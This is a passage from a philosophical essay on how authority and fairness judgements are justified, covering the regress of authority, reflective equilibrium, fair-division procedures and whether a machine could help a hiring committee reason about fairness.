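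### Who authorises whom

The regress of authority is easier to see in a firm. The owners authorised the director, company law gives owners that power, a legislature passed the law, and voters elected the legislature. Earlier laws decided who could vote, and the people who made those laws also got their authority from somewhere. Zaire gives a cynical account of how such series end. When two monkeys want the same banana, whoever gets to form the committee that decides what is fair is the one who got the banana.

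If the right to decide could come only from someone who already had it, nobody could ever have acquired it. This regress is vicious, and it would rule out human authority as well as machine authority. Anyone who thinks that some people have legitimate authority must therefore accept that it can arise in another way, for instance through a procedure that people have good reason to accept. The regress then gives no separate reason to exclude machines. A machine could hold delegated authority in the middle of such a series, though neither it nor the director could gain authority simply by announcing a definition of fairness.

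### How people stop

Committees reach decisions, so people must have ways of ending these series or doing without an end. One way is to stop treating justification as a chain. Rawls called the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, people also consider rival theories and background beliefs about people and society.

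The committee might be certain that it is unfair to reject people because biased managers marked them down. If predictive parity allows this, the members can restrict or abandon the metric. They might then find that an old shortlist they had thought acceptable violates their new principle, and change their minds about the shortlist. No belief has to be final, because each can support or correct the others. The members can also start before they have justified any rule, because they are already fairly confident of some verdicts. Xannon remarks with some surprise that people can be surer of a result than of the procedure meant to produce it.

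The usual objection is that prejudices can fit together too. An employer who was certain that women should give up their jobs when they married could have built consistent principles around that belief. Wide reflective equilibrium would require the employer to consider rival theories and the evidence about women's work, which makes this harder but not impossible.

As with Rawls's panel of judges, a machine could help by finding conflicts and overlooked cases. To reach an equilibrium of its own, it would need judgements stable enough to adjust. A model that reverses its verdict when someone changes the format of the question has few such judgements. A more consistent model would start with judgements learned from other people, as everyone does.

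People can also agree on a procedure and accept whatever it produces. Two people with incompatible theories of fairness can still share a cake by letting one cut it and the other choose a piece. This ends the dispute without showing that the result is fair. A machine could design or run the procedure, and it might help that the machine has no stake in the result, though not if the party seeking the largest share built it. For hiring, the hard part is deciding who has to agree, because the rule will also apply to next year's applicants, and nobody knows yet who they are.

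People can take a stand and give no further reason. Zangwill asked whether morality, on Dworkin's account, is "held up by nothing". Dworkin replied that the metaphor cannot apply to everything people believe taken together, because nothing would be left outside to hold it up. In his view, moral claims need moral reasons, and the lack of any other kind of support does not count against them.

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, thinks that moral reasoning starts from human nature. He agrees with Yudkowsky that ethics has a lot to do with logic, but points out that logic needs starting assumptions and cannot show by itself that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He thinks the assumption that they are better comes from the biology of conscious social animals with certain needs. He also doubts that algorithms could get far in moral philosophy, since no program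 can produce all and only the truths of number theory. But a program that cannot find every truth can still find some, and the committee only needs help with a few.

If Pigliucci is right about the starting points, a machine with no needs would not find them in its own nature. It could still reason from ours, as a vet can work out what a horse needs without being a horse. Goodman would add that when reasons run out, only a moral agent can commit to one conception of fairness over another. Even if he is right, the committee would have to make only that commitment itself, and could then use the machine to work out what it implied for the next shortlist.
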